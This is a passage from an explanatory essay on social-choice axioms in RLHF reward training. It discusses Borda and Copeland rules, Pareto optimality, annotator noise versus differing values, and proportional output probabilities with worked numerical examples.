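*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that training works well in practice, despite violating so many axioms, because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. The paper assumes exactly one label for every pair of outputs and unrestricted rewards. An output's Borda total is then its number of wins. If the labels form a ranking, training recovers it, so it satisfies pairwise majority consistency. If one output wins all its comparisons, making it the Condorcet winner, training ranks it first.

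But under this assumption, the majority on each pair is just one person's label. Take the earlier profile of nine voters, in which a beats both b and c by 5 to 4, while b beats c by 7 to 2. Suppose a voter drawn independently at random labels each pair. Output a, the Condorcet winner, wins both its comparisons 31 per cent of the time, and b wins both of its own 35 per cent of the time. The labels are therefore more likely to make b the Condorcet winner than a, so the theorem's guarantee may not apply to the actual majority's choice.

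Xiao and colleagues also prove that Pareto optimality fails under their assumption. If each pair has one label, with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a, all three outputs get the same reward, even though the only label comparing a with b favours a.

If there are several labels per pair, one recommendation is to replace them with the majority's choice before training. With unrestricted rewards and complete rankings, the result is Copeland's rule, which satisfies both axioms. On the twelve rankings, b and c would tie, with rewards about 1.10 above those of a and d. Linear rewards trained on the same majority labels can violate Pareto optimality.

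When only one annotator ranks the outputs for a prompt, that prompt has no disagreement to resolve. Annotators then disagree only across prompts, through features that the outputs share. Analyses of unrestricted rewards omit this disagreement, so the results on linear rewards may describe such data better despite their simplicity.

### Different values or only noise

Ge and colleagues argue for axioms because they think annotators can legitimately hold different values. Bradley–Terry training comes from a statistical tradition in which people make random errors about a common truth. If that model is correct and the true reward is linear, linear training finds the correct order with enough data, and the counterexample with opposed groups can't arise.

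When annotators differ only by noise, enforcing the axioms on a small sample can do harm. Suppose each annotator has a 60 per cent chance of correctly preferring y to x. Three annotators will unanimously choose x in 6.4 per cent of cases. A method that must respect every unanimous preference would preserve these errors, while an ordinary fit could correct them using evidence from similar outputs. Replacing labels with majorities also discards the size of each majority.

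If annotators differ in values, there may be no true order to recover. Reversing a unanimous preference is then hard to defend, because nobody benefits from it. Pairwise majority consistency is more controversial, because it gives the minority no influence on any pair, however large or committed the minority is.

A developer can find out whether annotators disagree because of noise or different values by asking the same people again. If the cause is pure noise, annotators contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other. If they differ in values, they repeat their own answers but still disagree with other people. A developer can't distinguish these cases from data with one label per pair. The twelve annotators gave only three different rankings, which looks more like three sets of values than random error.

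Hollender and Kraiczy suggest also applying the axioms when the voters are written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A large group of human raters will rarely be unanimous about a pair of responses, but three principles can often favor the same one. A response that is worse on all three principles should not get a higher reward, whether or not human disagreement is noise.

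### After the language model is optimised

With six equally likely outputs and β = 1 in the formula from the first section, the reversed preference in the counterexample has almost no effect. The trained model produces R 9.8 per cent of the time and R′ 9.5 per cent. With β = 10, it almost always produces P or P′, and R and R′ together appear about once in ten thousand responses.

The reversal matters most outside the training data, because the same weights apply to every new output. An output at (4, 0) would get a reward of about 1.69, compared with 0.93 for P. Moving from P to this output changes the features by (2, −1), which is 20 times the change from R′ to R. Since all three annotators prefer R′ to R and their preferences are linear, they must all prefer P to the new output. Yet with β = 10, training makes the new output about 2,000 times as likely relative to P as it was before. A reversed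 preference between two near-copies can therefore reveal a direction in which optimisation makes outputs worse for all three annotators, provided the language model can produce outputs that far away.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a single order should be the aim. It considers two outputs with almost equal support. If training only maximises the average reward, the language model always produces the slightly more popular one, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the result.

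The penalty for straying from the starting model softens this. If a and d were the only outputs, the annotators would prefer d by 7 to 5. With equal starting probabilities and β = 1, Bradley–Terry rewards would lead the model to produce d in 58 per cent of cases, the same as its share of the votes. With β = 10, it would produce d in 97 per cent. Xiao and colleagues call the outcome with β = 1 preference matching. They prove that Bradley–Terry rewards achieve it whenever the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model and we turn the rewards directly into probabilities, as with β = 1.

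Kim and colleagues propose two axioms for these probabilities. The first requires each output's probability to be at least some positive fraction of its share of first places. The second limits how probable a group can make its favourite output by misreporting its preferences. This limit depends on the group's share of the population, and only a group that includes everyone can make its favourite certain. Borda fails both axioms. So do maximal lotteries, which choose probabilities that no other lottery beats on average in head-to-head votes. The table shows the probabilities, in per cent, that these methods produce from the twelve rankings.

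| Method | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random annotator's first choice | 42 | 33 | 0 | 25 |
| Borda winner | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximal lottery | 50 | 17 | 33 | 0 |

The maximal lottery never produces d, although a quarter of the annotators rank it first. Choosing a random annotator's favourite satisfies both axioms perfectly, but no method can do this from pairwise data alone, because different shares of first places can give the same pairwise results. We can tell only from the pairwise counts in the twelve rankings that the number of annotators who rank each option first is at most 5 for a, 4 for b, 3 for c and 3 for d. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares fit the comparisons and choose probabilities close to them. They prove that their method satisfies both new axioms and Pareto optimality.

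Their notion of proportionality counts only first choices, as they acknowledge. A perfectly proportional model would never produce c, the antiplurality winner.
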